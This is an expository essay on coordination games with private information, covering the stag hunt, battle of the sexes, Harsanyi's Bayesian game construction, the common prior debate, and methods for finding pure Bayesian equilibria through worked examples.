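# Coordination games with private information: pure equilibria, Harsanyi's Bayesian framework and risk dominance

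## Coordination games and why they have several equilibria

In a coordination game, two people each choose between two actions, and each wants to match the other. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right, and crash otherwise. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, borrows the philosopher David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who get nowhere unless both pull. A man who expects the other to rest does better to rest too.

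Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Its standard notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium. A coordination game has at least two Nash equilibria, which makes it hard to predict what the players will do. Prediction is even harder when each player has private information about their own stakes, such as how hungry they are or how bad a crash would be for them.

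### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. A player who is unsure what will happen judges an action by its average payoff, weighted by probability. Here two players choose at the same moment, and neither can hold the other to a promise. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built the theory of this kind of play on the assumption that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

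The best-known coordination game grew out of a remark by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about men hunting a deer. Each has to keep to his post if the hunt is to succeed, and each will run off if a hare happens to pass. In the modern version, as Skyrms sets it out, one hunter can catch a hare alone, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a deer is worth much more than a hare. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a handbook survey of equilibrium theory, puts numbers on the story and leaves one of them open. Call the resulting game g(x):

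| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, x+1 |
| **Hare** | x+1, 0 | x, x |

In each cell, the first number is the row hunter's payoff and the second is the column hunter's. A hunter who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who hunts hare gets x if the other does too and x+1 if the other hunts stag. Skyrms explains the extra 1 by the fact that a lone hare hunter has no competition for the hares. Most of the game's interesting properties depend on x, the safe payoff, which is the least a hare hunter can get.

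### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

An action is a best reply to the other player's action if no alternative gives a higher payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, one for each player, that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict if each action is the only best reply to the other, so a player who switches alone loses.

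Suppose x = 2. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, and a hunter who switches alone to hare gets 3. If both hunt hare, each gets 2, and a hunter who switches alone to stag gets 0. Both outcomes are therefore strict equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 but would get 2 by switching, and the hare hunter gets 3 but would get 4 by switching, so neither mismatched outcome is an equilibrium.

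By the same comparisons, hunting stag together is a strict equilibrium when 4 is more than x+1, which means x below 3, and hunting hare together is a strict equilibrium when x is above 0. So the game has two strict equilibria for every x between 0 and 3, and outside that range it is no longer a coordination game. With x above 3, Hare is dominant, meaning that it gives a hunter more than Stag whatever the other hunter does. With x below 0, hunting hare together is worse than coming home with nothing, and Stag is dominant. The borderline values produce ties. At x = 3, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 4 from either action, so hunting stag together is still a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one.

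Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but the proof does not determine how many there are. Nash also pointed out that in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the players the same payoffs, so having several matters little. In other games, payoffs can differ between equilibria. In g(2), for example, one equilibrium gives each hunter 4 and the other gives each hunter 2.

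Having several equilibria also weakens one of the main reasons for believing in equilibrium. Nash argued, in a passage van Damme quotes, that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should not make anyone want to act against it. Only a Nash equilibrium can meet the last condition, but in g(2) two outcomes meet it, so the prediction is not unique. Theorists have proposed many more demanding definitions of equilibrium, but these do not restore uniqueness, because a strict equilibrium satisfies them all, as van Damme observed in 1994.

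### The critical probability and the mixed equilibrium

What a hunter should do depends on how likely the other is to hunt stag. Let p be that probability, as one hunter judges it. Going for the stag then pays 4p on average. Going for the hare pays x+1 with probability p and x with probability 1−p, which averages x + p. Stag is therefore a best reply when

4p ≥ x + p, that is, when p ≥ x/3.

The threshold x/3 is the critical probability, meaning the probability of being joined at which a hunter is indifferent between the two actions. It rises as the safe option improves. With x = 0.3, a 10% chance of being joined is enough to justify hunting the stag. With x = 2 the threshold is 2/3, and with x = 2.7 the hunter needs to be 90% sure. Risk dominance, one of the two usual criteria for choosing between equilibria, is based on comparing such thresholds.

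The critical probability also gives a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. If each hunter goes for the stag with probability x/3, the other is indifferent between the actions, so randomising with the same probabilities is a best reply. Van Damme mentions that such a strategy can be read either as the player deliberately randomising or as the other player's beliefs about what they will do.

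In the mixed equilibrium at x = 2, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 2/3. They hunt stag together with probability 4/9, hunt hare together with probability 1/9, and make different choices with probability 4/9. Each hunter's expected payoff is 8/3, more than the 2 from hunting hare together and less than the 4 from hunting stag together. This equilibrium is odd as a prediction. If x rises, hares become more attractive, yet the hunters go for the stag more often, because each hunter's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent. The equilibrium is also delicate, since a hunter who believes the other will hunt stag with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3 is no longer indifferent and should go for the stag.

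### Battle of the sexes

The hunters at least agree that hunting stag together is the better of their equilibria. In the game that textbooks call battle of the sexes, the players disagree. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one would rather hear Bach and the other Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

*Expanding the educational message conveyed by the "Battle of the Sexes" game* (Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa, 2025) traces the story to a 1957 book, in which the choice was between a prize fight and a ballet. The payoffs in the table are the ones the game theorist Robert Aumann used in 1974.

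Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria, since a player who deviates alone gets 0. The Bach lover should go to Bach if the other will be there with probability at least 1/3, and to Stravinsky only if the other will be there with probability at least 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the other's favourite. Choosing the concert by a joint coin toss would give each an average of 3/2, as Aumann noted, but this requires a signal that both can see. Without one, the payoffs give no reason to prefer either concert, because swapping both the two people and the two composers leaves the table unchanged.

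Whether a story like this is a coordination game depends on the payoffs. Luzzati and colleagues split each payoff into the value of company and the value of the event. Suppose a favourite event is worth 4 and a disliked one 0. If company is worth 5, an evening together gives a payoff of 9 at one's favourite event and 5 at the other, while going alone to one's favourite gives 4. Each person would then rather join the other than go alone, so both matching outcomes are equilibria. If company is worth only 3, joining the other person at the disliked event gives 3 and going alone to one's favourite still gives 4. Each person's favourite is then dominant, and they spend the evening apart. The stag hunt likewise stops being a coordination game when x exceeds 3.

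### Strategic complements

In both games, an action becomes more attractive to a player as the other player becomes more likely to take it. Economists call such actions strategic complements. In g(x), the advantage of Stag over Hare is 3p − x, which rises with p. Actions are strategic substitutes when more of an action by one player makes it less attractive to the other. Both terms appear in the study of competition between firms, where *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper on companies that meet in more than one market, uses them to work out when aggression in one market pays off in another. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990) covers many games with strategic complements, including bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology. In a bank run, a depositor has more reason to withdraw money the more other depositors withdraw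 theirs. Van Damme credits Topkis with a 1979 proof that every game with strategic complements has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and that its equilibria include a largest and a smallest. If Stag is ranked above Hare, the largest equilibrium in g(2) is hunting stag together and the smallest is hunting hare together. A game with strategic complements can have several equilibria but need not. At x = 4, the advantage of Stag still rises with p but never exceeds −1, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare.

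### What the players know about the game

These calculations assume that both players know the whole table. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, calls this complete information, meaning that the players know the rules of the game, including everyone's payoffs. Under incomplete information, at least one player lacks some of this knowledge. Harsanyi thought a major weakness of the existing theory was that it dealt almost only with complete information, because people in business, politics and war often do not know what the other side wants or can do.

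Harsanyi warns against confusing incomplete information with imperfect information, which means that players don't know all the moves already made, including moves by chance. In poker, every player knows the rules and the ranking of the hands, so information is complete, but nobody sees the cards dealt to the others, so it is imperfect. The stag hunt with a known x also has complete but imperfect information, since each hunter chooses without seeing the other's choice. If each hunter knows their own x and can only guess at the other's, the information is incomplete. Harsanyi's central idea was to turn a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information by imagining that a chance move deals each player a type, meaning everything they privately know that bears on the game, from a probability distribution that both players know.

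Such private knowledge can change what a hunter should do even when the hunter's own payoffs stay the same. Suppose a hunter has a safe payoff of 2, and so needs a 2/3 chance that the other will hunt stag, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the other's safe payoff is above 3. A partner with a safe payoff above 3 will hunt hare whatever the first hunter does. Even if every other possible partner would hunt stag, the chance that the partner hunts stag is at most 60%, so the first hunter should hunt hare. If the partner's safe payoff is in fact also 2, the two could have hunted stag together had they known. A partner who suspects that the first hunter is reasoning this way also has less reason to hunt stag.

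With private payoffs, an equilibrium is a pair of plans rather than a pair of actions, and each plan gives an action for every type the player might be. An analyst has to find which pairs of plans are best replies to each other, type by type, and, if there is more than one, which of them to expect people to play. The second problem is about as old as the theory. One of the short examples in Nash's 1951 paper is a game with two matching equilibria, with payoffs to the players of 1 and 2 in one and 2 and 1 in the other, and unequal penalties for a mismatch. Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of the two, but did not explain why.

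## Writing private information as a Bayesian game

When the hunters cannot see each other's safe payoffs, each has to act on a belief about the other's. Because the second hunter's action depends partly on a belief about the first hunter's payoff, the first also needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about what the second believes about it, and so on without end. Harsanyi called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and thought the endless series was the main reason the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress. If beliefs are probabilities, a first-order belief is a probability distribution over payoffs, a second-order belief is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. Harsanyi instead described the whole situation with a single probability distribution, from which an analyst can work out the beliefs of every order.

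### Harsanyi's construction

The first step is to turn every kind of ignorance into ignorance about payoffs. Players may not know what physical result their actions will have, how much the other player values a result, or which actions the other can take. The first two are already ignorance about payoffs, since a payoff is the value of the result. Harsanyi converted the third by treating a missing action as an available one with a very bad payoff. Suppose one hunter does not know whether the other owns a spear, and nobody can hunt stag without one. The analyst can let the other hunter choose Stag in either case, but assign a very large negative payoff to choosing it without a spear. A hunter without a spear will then never choose Stag, just as if the action were unavailable. If neither hunter knows something, such as whether there is a stag in the wood, the analyst uses the average payoff.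 The payoff of 4 for a shared stag could be the average from a stag worth 8 that is there half the time.

Next, the analyst writes down each player's possible types. A type, which Harsanyi called an attribute vector, lists the player's own payoffs and beliefs about the other player.

Chance then draws a pair of types from a joint probability distribution that both players know. Harsanyi called it the basic probability distribution, and economists now usually call it the common prior. Each player learns their own type, knows only what the distribution implies about the other's, and chooses an action.

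The new game has complete but imperfect information, since both players know the odds in the lottery but neither has seen its whole result. Harsanyi called it Bayes-equivalent to the original if it has the same actions, types and payoffs, and if each player's beliefs in the original match the probabilities the lottery gives once that player knows their own type. Harsanyi postulated that a player would choose the same way in both games, since a Bayesian player uses personal estimates just as they would use known odds. Strictly, the equivalence holds for the situation as one particular player sees it, and the other player may see it differently.

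### Two types of hunter

Let each hunter be one of two types. Type C, the coordinating type, has a safe payoff of 2 and wants to match the other hunter. Type H has a safe payoff of 4, so Hare is dominant. The joint probabilities are:

| | Column hunter is C | Column hunter is H |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunter is C** | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Row hunter is H** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The row hunter is a C with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A row hunter who learns that they are a C should therefore think the other hunter is a C with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A row hunter who learns that they are an H should think the other hunter is a C with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The table is symmetric, so the column hunter's beliefs are the same.

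These types are correlated. Perhaps both hunters use the same wood, so a hunter who finds it full of hares has reason to think the other has too. If the types were independent, with each hunter still a C with probability 0.8, the four probabilities would be 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. A hunter of either type would then give the other hunter a 0.8 chance of being a C, because their own type would tell them nothing about the other's.

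The difference can change what a hunter should do. Suppose the safe payoff of the C type were 2.5, making its critical probability 2.5/3, or about 0.83. If all Cs hunt stag and all Hs hunt hare, a C should hunt stag in the correlated case, where its chance of being joined is 0.875, but hare in the independent case, where the chance is 0.8.

### Where the lottery comes from

Nobody holds such a lottery before a real hunt, and Harsanyi offered two ways to interpret it. Either the two hunters are fixed and chance determines their attributes at the start of the game, or chance draws the hunters themselves from populations that contain every type. If types are correlated, chance has to draw the hunters in pairs. In the example, 70% of pairs consist of two Cs, 20% of a C and an H, and 10% of two Hs.

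Harsanyi thought that drawing people from populations better described how such situations arise, as seen by an outsider who knows only what the players know in common. But a formal game needs its players fixed before anything happens, so he used the lottery over attributes. This requires the odd assumption that a hunter exists for a while without knowing how much they like hare.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested a version that avoids this. Each type is a separate player, so the example has four players, who all choose an action. A lottery then picks one row hunter and one column hunter whose choices count. Everybody knows their own type from the beginning, but the game contains fictitious players.

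### Strategies and Bayesian equilibrium

A strategy in the constructed game is a function from types to actions. A hunter with two types and two actions has four pure strategies: always Stag, always Hare, Stag if C and Hare if H, and Hare if C and Stag if H.

The analysis needs a hunter's plan for both types, even though the hunter knows whether they are a C or an H. Aumann (1987) explains why in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. The other hunter does not know which type was drawn and has to allow for both, so a C who wants to predict what the other hunter will do has to consider what the other expects an H to do.

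A Bayesian equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that every type's action is a best reply, given that type's beliefs and the other player's strategy. Suppose both hunters plan to hunt stag if C and hare if H. A C who hunts stag gets 4 with probability 0.875 and 0 otherwise, an average of 3.5. Hunting hare would give the same C 3 with probability 0.875 and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.875. Stag is therefore a C's best reply, and Hare is best for an H whatever the other does, so the pair of plans is a Bayesian equilibrium. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, the second of Harsanyi's three papers, proves as its central result that the Nash equilibria of the constructed lottery game are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game. An analyst can therefore look for Bayesian equilibria by applying the ordinary tools for Nash equilibrium to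 the lottery game.

### Payoffs before and after a player learns their type

The normal form of the game gives each player's average payoff from a pair of plans before the lottery. The semi-normal form gives each type's average payoff after the lottery, when players know their types. In the equilibrium above, a C expects 3.5. An H hunts hare, getting 5 if the other is a C and 4 if not, for an average of 4.5. Before the lottery, a hunter expects 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.7.

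Either form can be used to find equilibria. Harsanyi's first theorem is that a plan which maximises a player's average payoff before the lottery also maximises the payoff of each type, except perhaps types with probability zero. A mistake by any other type would lower the average. In the example, a C who switches to Hare loses 0.625, and since a hunter is a C 80% of the time, the average falls by 0.5.

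Harsanyi nevertheless warned against relying on the normal form, which can give strange answers when players can make binding agreements. Suppose the hunters could sign a contract to hunt stag whatever their types. Each would then get 4 for certain, against an average of 3.7 in the equilibrium, so both would sign if they did not yet know their types. But hunters already know their types when they meet. A C would sign, since 4 is more than 3.5, and an H would refuse, since 4 is less than 4.5. An analyst who looked only at the normal form would therefore predict a contract that an H would refuse. Harsanyi's own example was a two-person cooperative game. He explained that the normal form treats players as committing themselves immediately, whereas in a Bayesian game they do so only after learning their types.

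### Types as summaries of endless beliefs

The constructed game still contains the endless series of beliefs, but the four numbers in the table determine all of it. A C believes the other player is a C with probability 0.875, while an H believes this with probability 0.5. A C therefore believes there is a 0.875 chance that the other player assigns probability 0.875 to facing a C, and a 0.125 chance that the other player assigns it probability 0.5. The same reasoning gives the beliefs at every further level.

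Harsanyi started from types and derived the players' beliefs from them. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* that, under mild technical conditions, any coherent series of beliefs can serve as a type. A series is coherent if each layer of beliefs agrees with the layers below it. Mertens and Zamir began with the set of possible payoffs and considered every endless coherent series. They proved that each one fixes exactly one probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' series, and that every such distribution comes from some series. Types can therefore be defined consistently, even though a player's type includes beliefs about the other player's type, which in turn includes beliefs about the first player's.

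The set Mertens and Zamir constructed is enormous, and analysts rarely work with it directly. Aumann cites their construction as the fully general treatment but uses a model with finitely many states, arguing that it makes the same points more simply. Analysts usually pick a few types and take responsibility for leaving out the rest.

### What to put into the types

In the simplest version, a hunter's type is only their safe payoff. This is enough if that payoff is the only thing the hunter knows that the other does not, but players often have other private information. Harsanyi's example was two companies competing on price, where each is unsure of the other's costs and finances, and of how much the other knows about its own. Chance then has to draw two things for each company, its own circumstances and what it has learned about its rival.

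The same could happen in the hunt if a C has sometimes caught sight of the other hunter's stock of hares. A C who has seen it and a C who has not have the same payoffs but different beliefs, and they may act differently, so they are two types. Aumann's general rule is that the players cannot be unsure about the structure of the model itself, meaning who can tell which situations apart. If one player could be unsure whether another has noticed something, the description of the situation is incomplete, and the analyst should split it into more cases until the doubt is part of the lottery. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, gives an extreme case, an auction in which everybody may happen to know what the object is worth to everybody else, but nobody knows whether the others know this too.

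The analyst must also decide whether the types are correlated. Independent types suit private differences such as appetite or taste, and they simplify beliefs because every type of a player has the same belief about the other player's type. Harsanyi used independent disturbances in 1973 to reinterpret mixed equilibria. Correlated types suit hunters whose payoffs have a common cause, including when both observe the same payoffs with slightly different errors.

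### Beliefs that fit no joint distribution

In the example, we derived the beliefs from the joint probabilities. An analyst who starts from beliefs may find that no joint distribution produces them. For example, suppose the row hunter's beliefs are unchanged, with a 0.875 chance that the column hunter is a C if the row hunter is a C, and 0.5 if the row hunter is an H. Suppose also that the column hunter thinks the types are independent, and puts 0.8 on the row hunter being a C whatever the column hunter's own type.

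Let h be the probability that both hunters are Hs. A row hunter of type H thinks the two column types are equally likely, so the probability that only the row hunter is an H is also h. A column hunter of type C thinks the row hunter is four times as likely to be a C as an H, so the probability of two Cs is 4h. A column hunter of type H also thinks the row hunter is four times as likely to be a C as an H, so the probability that only the column hunter is an H is 4h. A row hunter of type C thinks the column hunter is seven times as likely to be a C as an H, and by this route the probability of two Cs is 28h. The two values are equal only if h is zero, but then all four probabilities are zero and cannot sum to 1.

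With two types on each side and no belief equal to 0 or 1, there is a quick test. Take the odds that a row hunter of type C gives on the other being a C, and divide them by the odds that a row hunter of type H gives. Do the same for the column hunter. If a joint distribution exists, both ratios equal

(CC × HH) / (CH × HC),

where each pair of letters stands for the probability of that pair of types, so the ratios must equal each other. In the original table both are 7. For independent types both are 1. In the mismatched case the row hunter's ratio is 7 and the column hunter's is 1.

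Changing any one of the four beliefs alone breaks the equality. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012), a thesis that includes joint work with Dov Samet, shows that how rare consistent beliefs are depends on what the players can tell apart. In some structures, including the four-cell table, beliefs that fit a common prior are a vanishingly small subset of all possible beliefs. In others, every combination of beliefs fits one. For example, suppose the hunters know that they cannot both be Hs, because the wood has only one good patch for hares. Only three cells remain, and the players' beliefs link any two of them by a single route, so the beliefs cannot contradict each other and always fit some joint distribution.

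### Should the analyst assume a common prior?

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) proved that if a basic distribution exists, it is essentially unique, and recommended using a model with one unless there are special reasons not to. The theory can also handle inconsistent beliefs, and Selten's version of the game still works for them because it treats each type as a player with its own beliefs.

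Aumann gives the fullest defence of the common prior assumption. Economists let tastes differ from person to person without explanation, but Aumann argues that probabilities should be treated differently. People ask experts how likely something is and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but nobody asks an expert what their own tastes should be. On this view, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. People with a common prior can still hold different beliefs after learning different things, as a C and an H do in the example.

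Aumann also argues that little can be predicted without a common prior. In Aumann's example, a zero-sum game, players with different priors can both consistently expect to win 3. Hanson (2001) argues in *Why Common Priors* that two Bayesians must have the same prior if they think the process that gave them their priors was just as likely to have given each the other's. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that people regard the origin of their own prior as no better than the origin of anyone else's.

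The critics begin by noting, as Aumann concedes, that the common prior is the one part of the model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach itself. In the standard theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, a rational person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other but need not match anyone else's. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argues that rationality therefore gives no reason to assume that people start with the same probabilities. Savage liked to point out that after enough observations all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions. This gives some support to the common prior for hunters who have gone out together for years, but less for two strangers who meet once.

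Morris thought that perhaps the most compelling objection to assuming a common prior came from a theorem Aumann proved in 1976. If two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then the probabilities must be equal. But people often disagree openly. This argument seems to me weaker than it looks, partly because open disagreement falls short of common knowledge.

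The theorem also assumes common knowledge that both people update their beliefs as perfect Bayesians. So two people who disagree in public may have started from the same prior but doubt each other's reasoning.

Morris also rejected the claim that anything can happen once priors differ, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* takes up the same point by examining what still holds without a common prior. Hellman, for instance, measures how far a set of beliefs is from having a common prior, and shows that this distance limits how much two players can both expect to gain from a bet when their expectations are common knowledge. Small departures from a common prior therefore allow only small disagreements of this kind.

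Faruk Gul raised a different objection in a 1998 comment on Aumann's paper. In Savage's theory, a probability has meaning because it describes how somebody would choose between bets. A hunter who has always known that they are a C could never have bet on it, so the 0.8 chance of being a C doesn't describe a choice anyone could have made. If the stage before the lottery is a fiction, it is unclear what it means to say the players agreed then.

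One reply is to restate the assumption in terms of the players' current beliefs. With finitely many states, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which all types of both players would expect to gain. The mismatched beliefs above allow such a bet. Suppose the column hunter pays the row hunter 1 if both are Cs and 6 if both are Hs, while the row hunter pays the column hunter 3 if only the column hunter is an H and 5 if only the row hunter is. A row hunter then expects to gain 0.5 as either type, while a column hunter expects to gain 0.2 as a C and 1.2 as an H. A common prior would rule this out, because both hunters' average gains before the lottery would have to be positive, and one hunter's gain is the other's loss. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* uses a related idea to reconcile common priors with personal probabilities. It supposes that players reveal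 their probabilities by accepting gambles, and requires that nobody can make a sure profit from those gambles. The drawback is that the players' choices need no longer be statistically independent.

The reply gives the common prior a meaning, but does not show that real people have one. According to the Ohio State notes, the claim that they do is a matter of faith. Even if it is true at some level, the correct model may be impossible to write down, according to the notes, since it might have to start from a person's beliefs before they had their DNA.

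Much of the stag hunt analysis still holds without a common prior. With the mismatched beliefs, it is still a Bayesian equilibrium for each hunter to hunt stag if type C and hare if type H. A row hunter of type C expects the other to hunt stag with probability 0.875, and a column hunter of type C with probability 0.8, both above the critical probability of 2/3. Checking this requires only the beliefs of each type. But there is no longer a single answer to how often the hunters will bring home a stag, so the average payoffs before the lottery, such as the 3.7 in the example, are lost too.

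## Finding the pure equilibria when there are few types

If each player has only a few types, an analyst can find every pure equilibrium by listing plans and checking them. A player with two actions and k types has 2^k pure plans, so a hunter with four types has sixteen. The analyst takes one plan for each player and works out what every type would get from each action. For a type t, the average payoff from an action is

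the sum, over the other player's types u, of P(u | t) × (t's payoff from that action when the other player does what their plan says for u),

where P(u | t) is the probability that t gives to facing u. If no type of either player would gain by switching, the pair of plans is an equilibrium.

When one type of a player has a dominant action, there are fewer plans to check. Slantchev's lecture notes *Game Theory* (2008) start with a firm that decides whether to build a plant while a rival decides whether to enter its market. Only the firm knows whether building is costly or free. If the cost is high, the firm does better not to build whatever the rival does, which rules out two of its four plans. There is also no need to check every pair of plans. It is enough to take each plan of one player, find the other player's best reply, and see whether the first plan is a best reply to that.

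### Why checking type by type is enough

The alternative is to draw up a table with a row for each plan of one player and a column for each plan of the other, fill in the average payoffs before the lottery, and look for Nash equilibria. By Harsanyi's first theorem, both methods find the same equilibria if every type has positive probability. The average before the lottery is a sum with one term for each of the player's types, and changing one type's action changes only that type's term. A type with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so a bad choice by that type doesn't lower the average. Slantchev mentions the positive-probability condition in a footnote, and Osborne (2018), in the graduate lecture course *ECO2030*, makes it part of the definition of a Bayesian game.

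Checking by type is usually much quicker. A player with ten types and two actions has 1,024 plans, but against a given plan of the other player the analyst needs only twenty average payoffs.

### Example 1: a player who may want to avoid the other

Osborne's first example is a variant of the battle of the sexes. Player 1 still gets 2 for meeting at Bach, 1 for meeting at Stravinsky and 0 otherwise. Player 2 has two possible types. With probability q, player 2 wants to meet, and gets 1 for meeting at Bach and 2 for meeting at Stravinsky. With probability 1−q, player 2 wants to avoid player 1, and gets 2 for being at Stravinsky alone, 1 for being at Bach alone and 0 if player 1 is there too. Player 2 knows their own type, but player 1 knows only q.

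Player 1 has two plans and player 2 has four. In the full table, each column gives first the concert of the meeting type and then that of the avoiding type:

| | Bach, Bach | Bach, Stravinsky | Stravinsky, Bach | Stravinsky, Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, q | 2q, 2−q | 2−2q, 0 | 0, 2−2q |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 1−q | 1−q, 0 | q, 1+q | 1, 2q |

Working type by type is easier. If player 1 goes to Bach, the meeting type should go to Bach and the avoiding type to Stravinsky, so player 1 meets player 2 at Bach with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is 2q from Bach and 1−q from Stravinsky, so Bach is a best reply when q is at least 1/3.

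If player 1 goes to Stravinsky, both types of player 2 reverse their choices, so player 1 meets player 2 there with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is then q from Stravinsky and 2(1−q) from Bach, so Stravinsky is a best reply when q is at least 2/3.

The game therefore has two pure equilibria when q is at least 2/3, one when q is from 1/3 up to 2/3, and none when q is below 1/3. The thresholds are player 1's critical probabilities for the two concerts. They don't depend on how strongly the avoiding type prefers one concert to the other, as long as that type always wants to be where player 1 is not. ISEG's *static games with incomplete information*, a set of lecture slides from a Lisbon economics school, gives the avoiding type the opposite taste in concerts and has the same thresholds. Osborne and Slantchev both solve the game for q = 1/2 and find the single pure equilibrium, in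 which player 1 goes to Bach. Slantchev solves it once with the full table and once type by type.

There is no pure equilibrium when q is below 1/3. Suppose q = 0.2, so that player 2 is the avoiding type with probability 0.8. If player 1 plans to go to Bach, the avoiding type goes to Stravinsky, and player 1 does better by going there instead. If player 1 plans to go to Stravinsky, the avoiding type goes to Bach, and player 1 does better by switching back. Whichever concert player 1 chooses, player 2 will probably be at the other one, so the only equilibrium involves randomising.

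The table also shows why types with probability zero matter. At q = 1, player 2 certainly wants to meet, so the avoiding type's choice does not affect player 2's average payoff, and the table has four pure equilibria. In two of them, the avoiding type plans to go to the same concert as player 1, and both of these fail the type-by-type check.

Osborne also gives a version in which either player may want to avoid the other. The probability that player 1 wants to meet is 2/3, and the probability that player 2 does is 1/2, independently. The game now has sixteen pairs of plans, but only four best replies to work out. In one equilibrium, both types of player 1 go to Bach, while player 2 goes to Bach if they want to meet and to Stravinsky if they want to avoid player 1. Even a player 1 who wants to avoid player 2 goes to Bach, because player 2 will be at Stravinsky half the time and player 1 prefers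 Bach.

In the other equilibrium, player 1 goes to Stravinsky to meet player 2 and to Bach to avoid them, while both types of player 2 go to Stravinsky. This equilibrium only just holds, because the avoiding type of player 2 expects a payoff of 2/3 from either concert and would switch to Bach if the chance that player 1 wants to meet were any higher than 2/3.

### Example 2: hunters who may always hunt hare

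Now suppose that each hunter in g(x) independently has probability q of being a type that always hunts hare, such as the H of the earlier example with a safe payoff of 4. Otherwise, the hunter is a C with a safe payoff x between 0 and 3. Only C's action is left to choose, so each hunter has two possible plans.

Suppose that all Cs hunt stag. A C then finds a partner with probability 1−q. Stag pays 4(1−q) on average, and Hare pays x + (1−q). Stag is a best reply when

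3(1−q) ≥ x, that is, when q ≤ 1 − x/3.

When x = 2, the plan holds for q up to 1/3. With q = 0.2, a C expects 3.2 from Stag and 2.8 from Hare, so hunting stag is better. With q = 0.4, a C expects 2.4 from Stag and 2.6 from Hare, so the plan fails. In that case, 36% of pairs are two Cs, and each gets 2, when hunting stag together would give each of them 4.

If all Cs hunt hare, a C who switches to Stag gets 0, so all-Hare is an equilibrium for every q. If only one player's Cs hunt stag, they hunt alone and would rather switch to Hare. So there are two pure equilibria when q is at most 1 − x/3 and one when it is higher. When both exist, criteria such as risk dominance can be used to choose between them.

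The possibility of an always-Hare type lowers the expected payoff from Stag, but it never eliminates every pure equilibrium. An avoiding type can, because its preference for an action weakens as the other player becomes more likely to take it. The always-Hare type's preference for Hare does not grow when the other player becomes more likely to choose Stag.

### Letting the types switch in turn

If every type of both players finds Stag at least as attractive when more of the other player's types hunt stag, the analyst can find a pure equilibrium without listing any plans. This condition holds for types that want to match and for types with a dominant action.

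We start with every type of both players at Stag and repeatedly switch any type that would gain by moving to Hare, one at a time. Each switch can only make Stag less attractive to the other player's types, so a type that has moved to Hare never wants to move back. Each type therefore moves at most once, and since there are finitely many types, the process must stop. When it stops, no type wants to switch, so the result is an equilibrium.

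The equilibrium found in this way has more types hunting stag than any other. To see why, take any other equilibrium and consider the types that hunt stag in it. As long as none of them has switched to Hare, Stag is at least as attractive to each of them as it is in that equilibrium, where it is a best reply. None of them can gain by switching first, so none ever switches. Starting with every type at Hare and letting types switch to Stag gives the equilibrium with the fewest types hunting stag. If both processes end at the same equilibrium, it is the only one.

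*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) describes the same procedure for a much wider class of games, including games with many actions. The argument above uses only each type's beliefs, so it doesn't need independent types or a common prior.

The number of steps depends on how the types are spread out. Suppose that each hunter's safe payoff is independently 4 with probability 0.1, 2.8 with probability 0.2, 2.2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.4. There are 256 pairs of plans. Starting from Stag, the process runs as follows:

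| Chance that the other hunts stag | Type that leaves | Probability that type needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe payoff 4 | never hunts stag |
| 0.9 | safe payoff 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | safe payoff 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.33, for safe payoff 1 |

In the resulting equilibrium, only the hunters with a safe payoff of 1 hunt stag. Those with 2.2 would also hunt stag if their only risk were a 10% chance of meeting a dominant type, but they switch to hare because the hunters with 2.8 do. If everyone starts at Hare, nobody switches, so the other extreme equilibrium is all-Hare.

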